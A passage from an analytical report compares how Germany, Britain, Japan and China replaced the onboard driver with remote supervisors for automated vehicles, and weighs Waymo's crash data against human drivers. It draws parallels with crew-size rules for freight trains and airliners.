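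The idea of charging companies for driverless access may still spread. OPB's *Portland moves to regulate robotaxis* (2026) reports that in July 2026 a city council committee in Portland, Oregon discussed fleet caps, per-mile fees and fees to retrain drivers. A fee is easier for companies to accept than a requirement to put a driver in every car, and easier for cities to keep if the cars prove safe. But unless it is much higher than Washington, DC's, it will cover only a small part of what drivers stand to lose.

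## Germany, Britain, Japan and China: supervision from a distance

New York and Washington, DC kept a person in the car mainly because nobody managed to change the law. Germany, Britain, Japan and China changed their laws to let the driver leave the vehicle and made a person or company elsewhere responsible for it. These four countries show what can happen to a human-in-the-loop requirement once the driver's seat is empty. Germany requires a technically qualified person, Britain a licensed company, Japan a trained supervisor who needs no driving license, and China a remote safety officer.

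### The treaty that required a driver

The 1968 Vienna Convention on Road Traffic requires every moving vehicle to have a driver. It binds Germany and Britain, but the United States, Japan and China have not ratified it. An amendment that took effect on March 23, 2016 kept the driver requirement. It allowed automated systems if they met United Nations vehicle regulations or if the driver could override them or switch them off, according to Bodyshop Magazine's *Automated driving rules change* (2016).

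A second amendment, Article 34bis, removed that need. Under the text in Tractatenblad (2021), the Dutch treaty series, the driver requirement "is deemed to be satisfied" while a vehicle uses an automated driving system that complies with national rules. The UK government (2021) told Parliament that the change would help countries use automated vehicles responsibly. The convention still requires a driver in every moving vehicle, but since July 2022 software has been able to meet that requirement. NHTSA's 2016 letter to Google had much the same effect on American vehicle standards.

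The amendment left the important decisions to each country. According to a United Nations memorandum, the aim was a consistent approach on conditions that each party could accept. The amendment takes effect only where a country's own technical and traffic rules apply, so German approval does not cover a driverless truck in Poland, much as Texas law does not cover one in California.

### Global rules for the vehicle

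In January 2026 a UN working party agreed on a draft of a common technical standard, according to Connected Automated Driving's *UNECE GRVA Adopts Draft Global Regulation on Automated Driving Systems*. On June 24 the UN's forum for vehicle standards adopted the first global rules for fully automated driving. UN News' *New global rules clear the road for driverless vehicles* (2026) presented them as a way to prevent "fragmented national approaches". American companies make the same argument against state laws.

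The rules will require manufacturers to set up a safety management system, test on tracks, on roads and in simulation, and monitor vehicles in service. Manufacturers must also present a safety case that the automated system can perform the entire driving task, according to the summary in GlobalAutoRegs' *ADS* (2026). AUTOCRYPT's *The UN GTR for ADS* notes that the rules cover vehicles with no user ready to take over. Connected Automated Driving's *UNECE adopts first-ever global rules allowing fully autonomous vehicles* (2026) reports that the forum also amended about ninety older regulations, partly to accommodate vehicles without driver controls, and that China, the European Union, Japan, Britain and the United States endorsed the package.

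The binding version is not yet in force. The UN secretary-general received the draft regulation on July 28, 2026, and it will count as adopted unless enough member countries object within six months (United Nations, 2026). Adoption will therefore come in early 2027 at the earliest.

These rules cover vehicles and leave traffic law, including who must watch a vehicle, mostly to each country. They could still weaken the case for a remote supervisor. Once a manufacturer has shown that its software can do all the driving, a government that wants to keep requiring a supervisor will need other reasons, such as stranded passengers or blocked ambulances.

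### Germany's technical supervisor

Germany's 2021 law lets Level 4 vehicles run without a driver in areas approved by the authorities. It came a year before Article 34bis took effect, so the government still had to satisfy the older version of the convention. The law created a new role, the technical supervisor (*Technische Aufsicht*), partly so that a person could always switch the system off. EU law offered no alternative because its vehicle approval rules presupposed a driver, as the German parliament (Deutscher Bundestag) recorded in the reasons for the bill.

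The convention no longer requires such a person, but Germany has kept the role. Lawmakers may value it for safety or accountability, or nobody may have had a strong enough reason to reconsider it.

Germany's road traffic act, the *Straßenverkehrsgesetz* (Bundesministerium der Justiz, 1909), defines the supervisor as a natural person who can deactivate the vehicle and approve driving maneuvers. Suppose a delivery truck blocks the lane and the only way past is across a solid line. The car may not break traffic law on its own initiative. It must stop safely, propose a maneuver and send the supervisor enough data to judge it. If the supervisor approves, the car carries out the maneuver itself. The supervisor can also specify a maneuver in some situations that the system cannot handle.

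If a maneuver ordered by the supervisor would endanger anyone, the system must reject it and bring the car to a safe stop. The law thus has the software and the supervisor check each other, which is sensible when the supervisor sees the road only through cameras.

The supervisor does not have to watch continuously. The act requires a vehicle that can drive without permanent monitoring, and most of the supervisor's duties begin with a signal from the vehicle. The supervisor must immediately switch the system off when the vehicle signals that this is necessary, and contact the passengers when the vehicle makes a safe stop. Like California's remote assistants, a German supervisor therefore offers little protection against a hazard the car has not detected. Passengers can also switch the system off, and they can see the road.

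### An engineer at the desk

The qualifications are much stricter than California's. Under the 2022 ordinance, which appears in Bundesministerium der Justiz's *Autonome-Fahrzeuge-Genehmigungs-und-Betriebs-Verordnung* (2022), a technical supervisor needs:

- a degree or a state technician's certificate in mechanical, automotive, electrical or aerospace engineering
- training from the vehicle's manufacturer
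- a driving license for that class of vehicle
- a certificate of good conduct and no more than three penalty points.

The supervisor may delegate work to people without a degree if they have at least three years' experience in transport or the motor trade. These helpers need training every year, ending in a practical test with simulated breakdowns. Those who approve maneuvers also need a driving license. A company could therefore have one engineer responsible for a room full of experienced dispatchers, which would reduce the cost of meeting the degree requirement.

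Neither the act's provisions on the supervisor nor the ordinance's section on the role sets the number of cars one person may supervise. The workload limits that number in practice, because the supervisor must investigate why a car made a safe stop, and whether it needed to, before letting it continue. If each car makes one safe stop every 20 hours and an investigation takes 15 minutes, one person can handle at most 80 cars. Better software would make stops rarer and raise that limit without any change in the law.

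The degree requirement raises the cost of each supervisor. If an engineer costs $50 an hour, twice the illustrative wage used earlier, and oversees 20 vehicles, supervision costs $2.50 per vehicle-hour instead of $1.25. That is still a tenth of the $25 an onboard driver costs.

Germany also gave the duty firmer legal backing than California, whose rules for remote assistants apply only to companies that use such assistants. In Germany, the owner must appoint a supervisor and show that someone can switch off the automation and approve maneuvers "at all times". If the owner stops meeting the staffing rules, the authority must withdraw its approval of the operating area. Regulators can also ask for the supervisor's name and proof of qualifications.

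A supervisor who negligently breaches these duties can be liable for the resulting harm. German law presumes that a human driver was at fault in a crash unless the driver proves otherwise, but it does not apply this presumption to the supervisor, according to *Autonomes Fahren* (2026), a report by the parliament's research service, the Wissenschaftliche Dienste des Deutschen Bundestages. This seems fair to the supervisor, who may have had nothing to do with the crash. The vehicle's owner is liable regardless of fault, and compulsory insurance covers the claim. Victims can therefore be paid without a human supervisor, so compensation is a weak reason to keep one.

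During tests, Germany still requires an on-site technical supervisor who monitors the vehicle continuously and can override it. As in California, supervision is closest before the vehicle enters commercial service.

### What German industry wants to change

In February 2026, Bitkom, a trade association with more than 2,300 member companies, asked for a long list of changes. Bitkom's *Rechtsrahmen für autonomes Fahren zukunftsfest gestalten* (2026) proposes that a company, as well as a natural person, should be able to serve as technical supervisor. Bitkom argues that the degree requirement shuts out capable staff, and that a general academic degree is poor evidence that someone can work safely with a particular automated system. It also wants companies to be allowed to test vehicles with nobody on board.

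The objection to the degree requirement is reasonable, since an engineer who designs gearboxes has no obvious advantage in deciding whether a car should cross a solid line. The manufacturer's training and a practical test are more relevant to the job, and Germany already requires a practical test of the helpers. Letting a company hold the role is more questionable. This arrangement would suit a fleet that runs day and night, with different people handling breakdowns, maneuvers and passengers. But regulators would no longer have an identifiable person who must be qualified and reliable, unless the new rule set standards for the company's staff.

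Two of Bitkom's smaller requests could matter more in an emergency. It wants the phrase "at all times" to allow for brief network failures, and it wants to soften a rule that the owner must immediately remove a stopped vehicle from the road if it endangers traffic. Bitkom would instead apply the ordinary rules for broken-down cars, which can allow a safely parked vehicle to stay on the road. That is sensible for one car on a quiet street, but much less so for a hundred cars at once. Bitkom also recommended California's protocol for dealing with emergency crews as a model, which suggests that companies do not object to every requirement for human involvement.

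The degree requirement and the natural-person rule were still in the ordinance after it was amended in May 2026, but they had hardly faced commercial pressure. That month, the research service found that companies had not introduced Level 4 vehicles in Germany on any significant scale, although many cities had trials and some manufacturers planned to launch robotaxis in 2026. Studies and companies mostly attributed this to differences between countries' rules, which kept manufacturers from selling enough vehicles to make money. EU approval also covered only small series of Level 4 vehicles, up to 1,500 a year.

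If the UN regulation removes the main obstacle and fleets grow, the supervisor rule will start to cost companies substantial amounts. So far, Germany has kept its detailed remote supervision duty for five years while few vehicles have operated under it.

In 2025 Germany added a separate regulation that allows people to drive vehicles remotely. Technical problems had kept companies from making full use of the 2021 law, so the drafters hoped that remote drivers could take over where the automation reached its limits.

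Since 2017, German law has let a driver look away while a Level 3 system drives, provided the driver can take over promptly. Mercedes-Benz and BMW both won approval for such systems but announced in early 2026 that they would drop them because of high costs and low demand. Buyers apparently would not pay much for automation that still required them to sit in the driver's seat, ready to take over.

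### Britain's licensed operators

The Automated Vehicles Act 2024 distinguishes between journeys with a "user-in-charge", who sits in the vehicle and may have to take over, and journeys without one. For the second kind, the Act makes a licensed operator responsible for detecting and responding to problems during the journey. The operator will usually be a company. Bitkom cited this arrangement as the model for its own proposal.

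The Act sets no supervision ratio and, unlike Germany's ordinance, does not list qualifications for individual staff. It leaves these matters to regulations and license conditions, so ministers can tighten or relax the human role without a new act of Parliament. The Act is firmer about the vehicles, which must be at least as safe as careful and competent human drivers. That is a stricter standard than the average driver, since the average includes people who are drunk or texting.

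The British government plans to bring the whole Act into effect in the second half of 2027. In June 2025 it moved small passenger pilots forward to spring 2026, including services with no safety driver. These pilots use a separate permit for automated passenger services, so companies can carry passengers before the full operator-licensing system exists. A permit for a taxi-like service needs the consent of the local licensing authority (in London, Transport for London), a kind of power that Texas and Arizona took away from their cities.

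It is too early to tell whether Britain's requirement for human oversight will last, because the important details will be in rules that have not yet governed a large fleet. An operator license could require a well-staffed control room or little more than a telephone line and a towing contract.

### Japan's designated supervisor

Japan amended its Road Traffic Act to allow Level 4 services from April 2023. An operator needs a permit from the prefecture's public safety commission, which oversees the police. The operator submits a plan covering the route, the vehicles and the staff. Before granting a permit, the commission must ask the local mayor's opinion. For passenger services, it also considers whether the service would benefit local residents.

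The operator must appoint a "specified automated operation supervisor", who either rides in the vehicle or monitors it remotely. The supervisor needs training but no driving license, because the role involves no driving. A remote supervisor must check that the monitoring equipment works and end the automated operation immediately if it does not. After a crash, the supervisor must alert the emergency services and send someone to the scene. The duty to send someone resembles California's requirement for a local technician, which takes effect in 2028.

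The first permit went to a service in Eiheiji, a small town in Fukui prefecture, where seven-seat carts run at about 12 kilometers an hour along a former railway line. One person had been overseeing three carts there remotely since 2021 under a Level 3 arrangement. The 2023 law sets no national ratio of vehicles to supervisors, so the ratio depends on the plan each commission approves. A commission can accept a higher ratio for slow carts on a closed path than for taxis in Tokyo, but the ratio can also rise one permit at a time without public debate.

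In October 2023 one of the carts touched a parked bicycle because its cameras had failed to recognize the bicycle. Nobody was hurt, but the operator suspended the service until the following March. During that time it improved the software rather than adding supervision, as happened in San Francisco after the blackout.

### China's cities move the safety officer out

Chinese cities removed the onboard safety officer in stages. In Beijing, companies won permission in April 2022 to move the officer from the driver's seat to the front passenger seat, and in March 2023 to test with nobody aboard. Shenzhen's regulation, in force since August 2022, required a driver in conditionally and highly automated cars, and let fully automated cars run without one only in areas that the traffic police had designated. Wuhan moved faster, allowing Baidu, the technology company behind the Apollo Go robotaxi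 service, to charge for rides with only passengers in the car from August 2022. Baidu began with a handful of cars and had several hundred in the city by 2024.

China's national rules followed those of its cities. In December 2023 the Ministry of Transport issued trial guidelines that allowed fully automated taxis to use remote safety officers in designated areas, with the city government's approval. The guidelines required at least one officer for every three vehicles, the clearest supervision ratio that any of the four countries has published.

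The official ratio of three vehicles per remote safety officer is low for a growing business. Pony.ai, a rival of Baidu, told investors in 2025 that it was moving toward one remote assistant for every thirty vehicles. By the earlier wage formula, going from three vehicles per person to thirty cuts the cost of remote staff by 90%. How this figure fits with the guidelines is unclear. A "remote assistant" may not be the same as a "remote safety officer", and cities may apply trial guidelines loosely. Either way, Pony.ai's target was ten times the official number, as the cost hypothesis would predict for a fixed ratio.

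### The Wuhan outage

On March 31, 2026, more than 100 Apollo Go cars stalled on the streets of Wuhan, leaving passengers stuck inside. Local police suspected a system fault, according to The Star's *China suspends autonomous driving permits after Baidu outage* (2026). CarExpert relayed reports of at least three related crashes and of in-car emergency systems that did not work properly. Apollo Go blamed "network issues" and offered little further explanation.

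The supervision ratio strongly affects how long it takes to clear the streets in such an event. Suppose 100 cars stop and a remote worker needs five minutes to get each one moving. At one worker per three cars, about 33 people would be on duty and could clear the streets in roughly 15 minutes. At one per thirty, three or four people would need more than two hours.

But even a generous ratio of remote staff to cars helps only while the staff can reach the cars. If the network was the problem in Wuhan, more remote officers might not have helped, while a person in each car could have driven it to the curb. Germany and Japan both require the automation to stop when the link to the supervisor fails. That is a sensible precaution for one vehicle, but when a network failure stops a whole fleet, the cars can block traffic.

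Fortune (2026) compared the outage with San Francisco's blackout. Mary Ellen Carroll, head of the city's Department of Emergency Management, complained at a March hearing that police and firefighters had to move Waymo's cars themselves and were becoming "a default roadside assistance." Companies had moved their own staff out of the vehicles, and public employees ended up doing part of the work those staff used to do.

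China's regulators reacted more forcefully than California's. Bloomberg's *China Suspends Autonomous Driving Permits After Baidu Outage* (2026) reported that they stopped issuing new permits for Level 4 vehicles nationwide and told local governments to strengthen safety reviews. Companies could not add robotaxis to their fleets, start new pilots or enter new cities, and Baidu's service in Wuhan stopped during the investigation. These details came from unnamed sources, and The Standard's *China suspends new autonomous vehicle permits after Baidu outage Bloomberg News reports* noted that Reuters could not immediately confirm them. Pony.ai and WeRide continued to run their existing services.

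This was at least the second time regulators had paused new permits after an incident involving Baidu. Some cities later resumed issuing them after a safety review, and Momenta, another developer, received one of the first, for trials in Shenzhen, according to AutoTechInsight's *Mainland China resumes issuing robo-taxi permits after safety review*. None of these reports mentions an order to put safety officers back in the cars. Regulators temporarily limited the size of the fleets, which hurt companies that had done nothing wrong, but they did not change the human role.

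### Four versions of the remote role

| Country | Who is responsible | Supervision ratio | Power to intervene | Direction of change |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Germany | A technically qualified person | None fixed | Approves or specifies maneuvers and switches the system off | Kept since 2021, though industry wants companies to be able to hold the role |
| Britain | A licensed operator, usually a company | None in the Act | Responds to problems, with details left to regulations | Passenger pilots ahead of the full licensing system |
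| Japan | A trained supervisor, remote or aboard | None fixed nationally, with one person for three carts in Eiheiji from 2021 | Ends automated operation and sends help after a crash | From onboard to remote, one permit at a time |
| China | A remote safety officer, where the city approves | At least one for every three fully automated taxis, in trial guidelines | Helps or stops vehicles remotely | From onboard to remote as fleets grew, with a pause on expansion in 2026 |

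All four countries still require someone to be responsible for the vehicle, but they no longer require a person who could prevent a collision at the last moment. Only China published a numerical limit on how many vehicles a company can assign to each staff member. Companies there also had the largest fleets and the most to gain from exceeding the limit.

### National rivalry as a reason

Germany's transport ministry promoted the 2021 law as a chance to become the first country with driverless vehicles in regular service. When Britain brought its pilots forward, the government spoke of 38,000 jobs and of becoming a world leader in the technology. Both efforts resemble the way governors in Arizona and Florida courted companies, except that Germany and Britain were competing with other countries.

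Bitkom used the same argument against the details of Germany's technical supervisor requirement. It warned that Germany could lose competitiveness while other countries deployed vehicles much faster, and proposed changing the requirement as part of the solution. By May 2026 the government had not adopted its main proposals. International competition was a stated reason for removing the driver, but in Germany it has not yet been enough to loosen the rules for the technical supervisor.

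Japan's government gave a different reason, a shortage of bus and taxi drivers in aging rural areas. The shortage may help explain why drivers resisted less in Japan than in New York or Boston.

In China, the evidence that rivalry influenced regulators is mostly indirect. The Star described Chinese companies as competing with Waymo and other foreign rivals for world markets, but that was the reporter's background, not a regulator's explanation. After Wuhan, the authorities held back their leading companies while Waymo kept expanding. They were evidently willing to let those companies fall somewhat behind for a few months, but not to require a safety officer in every car again.

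## Why some human requirements lasted and others did not

By December 2026 a human-in-the-loop requirement still kept empty cars off New York's streets, while Arizona had gone more than eight years without one. The table below compares the vehicle cases, with costs per vehicle-hour based on the illustrative wage of $25 used earlier, or $50 for a German engineer. The table leaves out Texas because that state never required a person.

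| Case | Form of the requirement | Reason given | Cost to firms | Who could remove it | Who defended it | Outcome by December 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| California robotaxis | Test driver in the car | Safe testing | $25 | DMV | Drivers barely involved | Ended in 2018, except for early testing |
| California robotaxis | Staff who answer emergency officials within 30 seconds | Blocked emergency crews | Small, shared across a fleet | DMV and legislature | San Francisco safety officials | In force |
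| Arizona and Florida | Licensed person, at first in the car in Florida | Safe testing | Up to $25 | Governor in Arizona, legislature in Florida | Drivers barely involved | Ended in 2018 and 2019 |
| California heavy trucks | Safety driver in the cab | Safety and jobs | $25 | Governor and DMV | Teamsters, safety groups | Two vetoes, required only in early testing |
| Federal triangle rule | Driver to place triangles | Warning to traffic | Up to $25 | FMCSA | Unions, owner-operators, safety groups | Exemption until 2031 |
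| Federal vehicle standards | Brake pedal and other controls | Assumed a driver | Controls, and space for them | NHTSA | Unclear | Zoox exempt, pedal repeal proposed |
| State driver laws in Congress | Driver on board | Safety and jobs | $25 | Congress | Unions, safety groups | No override enacted |
| New York | Hand on the wheel, licensed driver in tests | Assumed a driver | $25 | Legislature and governor | Unions, taxi and ride-hail drivers | In force |
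| Massachusetts and Boston | Licensed driver in tests, permanent operator proposed in Boston | Safety and jobs | $25 | State legislature | Unions | State rule in force |
| Washington, DC | Test operator in the car | Safe testing | $25 | Council or transport department | Unions, ride-hail drivers | In force |
| Germany | Qualified technical supervisor | Power to switch the system off | $2.50 with 20 vehicles each | Parliament, government for details | Government, so far | In force, few vehicles |
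| Britain | Licensed operator | Response to problems | Depends on license terms | Parliament, ministers for details | Unclear | Full scheme due in 2027 |
| Japan | Trained supervisor | Stopping the service, sending help | $8.33 with three carts each | Parliament, local commissions for ratios | Unclear | In force |
| China | Remote officer for every three taxis | Remote help | $8.33 | Transport ministry and cities | Regulators | Trial guidelines, with one firm aiming for thirty cars per person |

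Cost alone does not explain these outcomes. An onboard driver costs about the same everywhere, yet California dropped the requirement before paid service began, and Washington kept it despite heavy lobbying. Remote duties cost less and have mostly lasted, but several are recent and few vehicles operate under them.

A third possible explanation, besides competitive pressure and better safety evidence, is that lawmakers meant to require a person only during testing, so the rule ended roughly as planned. The dates help distinguish these explanations.

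### When the rules changed and when the evidence arrived

| Date | Decision about the human requirement | Evidence on driverless safety |
|---|---|---|
| September 2017 | Texas allows cars with nobody inside | |
| March and April 2018 | Arizona and California let the driver leave | |
| July 2019 | Florida repeals its operator requirement | |
| 2021 | Germany allows remote supervision | |
| August 2022 | Wuhan allows paid rides with only passengers aboard | |
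| February 2023 | | Waymo reports on its first million driverless miles |
| April 2023 | Japan allows Level 4 services | |
| 2024 | | Comparisons at 7.1 million miles (crashes) and 25.3 million (insurance claims) |
| 2025 | FMCSA waives the triangle rule in October | Crash comparison at 56.7 million miles |
| February 2026 | New York's governor withdraws her driverless pilot | |
| April 2026 | California opens a path to driverless heavy trucks | |
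| July 2026 | NHTSA lets Zoox charge for rides | IIHS publishes its own comparison for Waymo |
| November 2026 | A Washington committee rejects driverless service | |

Arizona and California let cars run without a human driver almost five years before Waymo published *First Million Rider-Only Miles* (2023). Over those million miles, Waymo's cars had two collisions of the kind drivers typically report to the police. With only two, the 95% confidence interval for the collision rate runs from 0.24 to 7.2 per million miles. That range includes the 2022 national figure for human drivers, 3.3 crashed vehicles per million miles. So even in early 2023, Waymo's driverless crash record could not show that its cars were safer than human drivers.

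Before then, companies relied mainly on test miles with a safety driver and on simulations, such as Waymo's reconstructions of fatal crashes. This evidence had some value, but a clean record with a safety driver aboard doesn't show how the car would perform alone, because the driver may have prevented some crashes.

Some later decisions also came before the relevant evidence. Waymo's record on city streets is weak evidence about the safety of a self-driving 80,000-pound truck on a freeway. Zoox won permission to charge for rides even though outside researchers could not calculate its crash rate, because it does not publish its driverless mileage.

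Places with better evidence were also no more willing to drop the driver requirement. Florida dropped its requirement in 2019, when there was almost no driverless record to consult, while New York and Washington kept theirs in 2026, when data from hundreds of millions of driverless miles was available.

### How Waymo's crashes compare with human drivers'

The safety evidence is now strong for Waymo. On its safety page, Waymo reports 271.3 million miles without a human driver through June 2026, in Phoenix, the San Francisco Bay Area, Los Angeles, Austin and Atlanta. It compares its crashes with those that average human drivers would have had over the same distance in the same areas:

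| Type of crash | Expected with human drivers | Waymo | Reduction |
|---|---|---|---|
| Serious injury or death | 58 | 3 | 95% |
| Airbag deployment in any vehicle | 437 | 80 | 82% |
| Any reported injury | 1,024 | 183 | 82% |
| Injury crash with a pedestrian | 93 | 7 | 93% |
| Injury crash with a cyclist | 65 | 9 | 86% |
| Injury crash with a motorcyclist | 43 | 8 | 82% |

The counts in the first three rows follow from the percentages and differences that Waymo publishes and include crashes that were not Waymo's fault. Front-to-rear collisions show one of the smallest improvements, a 48% reduction in injury crashes, and account for almost half of the injury crashes that remain.

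The human benchmark comes from police crash reports and mileage data for the counties where Waymo operates. It covers passenger vehicles on similar roads, excluding freeways, and gives more weight to the districts where Waymo drives most. Waymo raises the human rate for any-injury crashes to account for the 32% that NHTSA estimates go unreported. It doesn't do this for serious injuries or airbag deployments, which probably makes those comparisons slightly less favorable to Waymo. Waymo doesn't adjust for time of day because it lacks the mileage data.

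Waymo's staff wrote the main papers behind this method, although a scientific journal reviewed them. *Where ADS Crashes Differ* (2026) summarizes their results. The 2024 paper covered 7.1 million miles and found 80% fewer injury crashes and 55% fewer police-reported crashes than the human benchmark. The 2025 paper covered 56.7 million miles and found that the largest reduction was in collisions between vehicles at intersections.

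The insurer Swiss Re, working with Waymo, measured safety by liability claims instead of police reports. Over 25.3 million miles, Waymo had 88% fewer property-damage claims and 92% fewer injury claims than drivers in general, according to *Credibility-Weighted Pricing of Autonomous Vehicle Liability Under Operational Design Domain Shift* (2026). Compared with people driving the newest cars, which have modern driver assistance, the reductions were 86% and 90%, so Waymo's advantage doesn't come mainly from having newer vehicles.

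The best outside check on Waymo's safety figures is IIHS's *Waymo’s driverless cars crash less often than people* (2026). IIHS researchers took federal crash reports from 2021 to 2024, removed duplicates and incidents that were not real crashes, and kept those they judged a reasonable person would have reported to the police. Of 736 crashes, 22% qualified. Waymo had 64 of these qualifying crashes in driverless operation, over about 50 million miles. That was 68% fewer than human drivers would have had. Waymo also had 81% fewer injury crashes, which is close to its own figure.

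Waymo's crash rate was 76% lower than human drivers' in Phoenix, 71% lower in Los Angeles and 35% lower in San Francisco, but 4% higher in Austin, where the sample was small. Streetsblog USA's *Report Waymo Surpasses the Way Too Low Human Driver Safety Bar* (2026) noted that inconsistent judgments about which crashes were reportable might explain the smaller reduction in San Francisco.

IIHS still depended on Waymo for the mileage, which companies do not have to report. The institute warned that the federal data were not good enough to monitor a large expansion continuously.

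Waymo's 271 million miles are too few to settle whether it prevents deaths. Philip Koopman said in The New Republic's *Waymos Aren’t Going to Solve Traffic Deaths* that the company would need a billion miles "before we know how fatalities turn out". A rough calculation supports him. The article puts annual American road deaths at 36,640, and Americans drive about 3.2 trillion miles a year, so there are about 11 deaths per billion miles. At that rate, human drivers would have had about three deaths over Waymo's mileage, so even zero deaths would be only borderline evidence of an improvement.

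Other critics question the comparison with human drivers. Streetsblog USA calls the human driver a "way too low" bar in its headline, and Britain's law sets a higher one. Zipper (2026) argued in *We Still Don't Know if Robotaxis Are Safer Than Human Drivers* that cities have many better ways to prevent fatal crashes, even if the cars prove safer. That is a reason not to neglect other measures, but it doesn't show that a robotaxi needs a person inside.

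These studies also don't compare a Waymo driving alone with a Waymo supervised by an attentive safety driver, which is the comparison that matters most for an onboard requirement. Of the 89 reportable Waymo crashes that IIHS identified, 25 happened during supervised operation, but IIHS published no crash rate for those trips. A safety driver might make the cars even safer, or might add little because people are bad at monitoring automation. The published crash rates can justify replacing an ordinary human driver, but they don't show that a safety driver would be useless. They also don't count harm that occurs without a collision, such as a delayed ambulance.

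### The limits of the timing test

Lawmakers could have taken safety seriously and still acted as early as they did. Companies cannot build a driverless safety record until some government allows driverless operation, so the first government to allow it had to act without one. A careful legislature might also have expected the cars to become safer than human drivers and wanted that benefit sooner.

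Arizona and California could have demanded more proof without requiring a driver permanently, by allowing a few driverless cars, reviewing their record independently and expanding the fleet in stages. California did not adopt something closer to this approach for new companies until 2026. Florida and later states could also have waited for results from Phoenix.

After 2023, the effects of commercial pressure and safety evidence are much harder to separate, because firms lobby harder where the technology works. A company whose cars still need safety drivers gains little from repealing a driver requirement. Once the cars can run alone, the company has a safety record to present and wages to save. Waymo campaigned in New York and Washington as its safety record improved, so a legislature that dropped its requirement could have been responding to the lobbying or to the record.

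The best tests are cases where political or economic pressure favored one outcome and the safety evidence favored another. FMCSA waived the warning-triangle rule for driverless trucks, which had strong commercial backing but little evidence of safety. Waymo had good safety evidence but faced organized opposition in New York, which kept its human requirement. Both outcomes suggest that political and economic pressure mattered more than crash data.

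Companies' engineering choices also suggest that they want to save on wages. Benjamin Fong wrote in *Has the Autonomous Trucking Revolution Arrived?* (2026) that truck developers do not want to settle for Level 3 automation, although it poses fewer technical and safety problems. A Level 3 truck would still need a driver in the cab.

Safety evidence may have done more to keep human requirements from returning than to end them. Supporters of Arizona's 2025 bill to put people back in automated vehicles would have had to argue against Waymo's favorable safety record over several years in Phoenix. But the state had also made itself a center for the industry by then, so the bill's failure doesn't show whether the safety record or the state's ties to the industry mattered more.

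### Requirements meant for testing

How the requirements were written partly explains which ones lasted. California's 2014 rules and Florida's 2012 law covered only testing, and Arkansas wrote a six-month limit into its requirement. When such a rule ends on schedule, it is not necessarily because companies defeated it.

A testing stage should end because the cars passed the test, but Arkansas's limit expires however well the cars drive, and California set no minimum test distance in 2018. California's 2015 draft rules would have required a licensed driver in every car even after testing, so the state had not planned all along to remove the person.

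New York, Massachusetts and Washington also wrote their driver rules for testing, and they are still in the testing stage. The design of these rules explains why many states never required a person in commercial cars, although it doesn't explain why testing led to driverless service in Phoenix but not in Boston.

### Two people on a freight train

American freight railroads have had a similar dispute over labor costs. Their average crew fell from about five people in the 1960s to two in the 1990s as technology improved, according to the Eleventh Circuit's *Florida East Coast Railway LLC v. Federal Railroad Administration* (2026). The two are an engineer, who drives, and a conductor, who manages the train and deals with unusual situations such as mechanical problems. More railroads have recently begun running some trains with one person.

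In July 2013 an oil train with a one-person crew derailed in Lac-Mégantic, Quebec, and the explosions and fires killed 47 people. The Federal Railroad Administration (FRA), which regulates railroad safety in the United States, proposed a minimum crew of two in 2016. It withdrew the proposal in 2019 because its data did not establish that one-person crews were less safe, and said the withdrawal preempted every state law on minimum crew size.

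Unions challenged the decision, and in 2021 the Ninth Circuit threw it out. The court reasoned that the FRA had in effect adopted a nationwide one-person rule, which did not follow from its original proposal. It also found that the agency had not addressed safety concerns and had given "no safety or economic justification" for overriding the states.

The FRA then reversed its position with an April 2024 rule that requires at least two people aboard most freight trains, with exceptions mainly for smaller railroads. A large railroad that wants to use one person must submit a risk assessment and show that the operation would be "as safe or safer" than with two. The agency cited freight trains nearly three miles long and a rise of more than 40% between 2013 and 2022 in the rate of accidents caused by human factors. It also noted that only a second person can effectively do certain jobs, such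 as securing a train with a hand brake.

At least 11 states had passed two-person crew laws by then, according to the Transportation Trades Department, a labor federation. The FRA expected its rule to preempt those laws, but this time a national requirement would replace them.

Six railroads and two trade groups sued. In August 2026 the Eleventh Circuit upheld the rule 2–1, holding that an agency may act without "gold-standard quantitative data". The judges also rejected a complaint that the FRA had ignored labor costs, partly because the agency might still approve one-person crews, as the Yale Journal on Regulation explained. The rule was still in the Electronic Code of Federal Regulations that month.

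The National Taxpayers Union's *Eleventh Circuit Upholds “Full Crew” Railroad Regulation, 2-1* objected that no substantial data showed that a second crew member was necessary, and that Congress had declined to set a minimum crew size. The complaint about data is reasonable, but the railroads had not proved that one person was as safe either. In 2019 the FRA treated the missing evidence as a reason to drop the requirement, but in 2024 it made railroads supply the evidence before they could remove a crew member. FMCSA shifted the burden of proof in the opposite direction when it waived the triangle rule.

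The Trump administration defended the crew rule it had inherited from President Biden. The BLET, a union of locomotive engineers and trainmen, gave the administration "full credit". The same administration waived the triangle rule for driverless trucks, so a general dislike of regulation can't explain both decisions. Railroad workers had a national union and an established job to protect, which may have helped them.

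A conductor also adds less to the cost of moving a ton of freight than a truck driver does, because the conductor's wage is spread over a whole train rather than a single load. And railroads can't move their tracks to a state with looser rules, as Uber did with its test cars. Still, case-by-case approvals could narrow the crew rule. PRIA's *One-Person Train Crews* (2026) reports that in April 2026 the FRA asked for comments on First Coast Railroad's request to use one-person crews.

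### Two pilots in an airliner

Europe requires two pilots on commercial flights in any jet or any aircraft with more than nine passenger seats. Manufacturers asked the European Union Aviation Safety Agency (EASA) to consider letting one pilot fly alone during the cruise while the other slept, so that long flights would need fewer pilots.

Researchers at the Dutch and German aerospace centers used interviews, a large survey and two simulator studies to examine for EASA whether leaving one pilot alone at the controls could be as safe as current practice. *Final Report on Risk Assessment for eMCOs and SiPOs* (Rutten, Zon and Roelen, 2025) describes periods alone of 120 to 150 minutes. Current guidance allows a pilot to nap for at most 45 minutes, followed by 20 minutes to wake up fully before taking control.

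In one simulator study, crews who had to end the rest period early struggled to work together again, partly because one pilot had just woken and had lost track of the flight. Earlier research suggested that grogginess could last up to 35 minutes, but this study found no effect on performance. The pilot left alone could also become ill, so the aircraft would need a reliable way to detect this.

Manufacturers proposed better cockpit systems to reduce these risks but did not give the researchers details of the systems that would support handovers between pilots. The researchers therefore could not estimate how well those systems would work.

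EASA concluded that, with current cockpit designs, equal safety with a smaller crew "cannot be sufficiently demonstrated" (AIN, *EASA Pauses Its Single Pilot Operations Research*, 2025). It had already moved its target date for a decision from 2027 to 2030 (Goytia, *EASA Delays Reduced-Crew Operations Decision to 2030*, 2025). IFALPA, the international pilots' federation, used the finding to argue against reducing the crew. IFALPA's members have jobs at stake, but the finding came from EASA's own research project.

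The two-pilot requirement survived because manufacturers had to show first that one pilot would be as safe as two, and they had not. The study did not prove that one pilot would be less safe. Arizona, by contrast, asked companies for a written statement in 2018, and nobody checked it.

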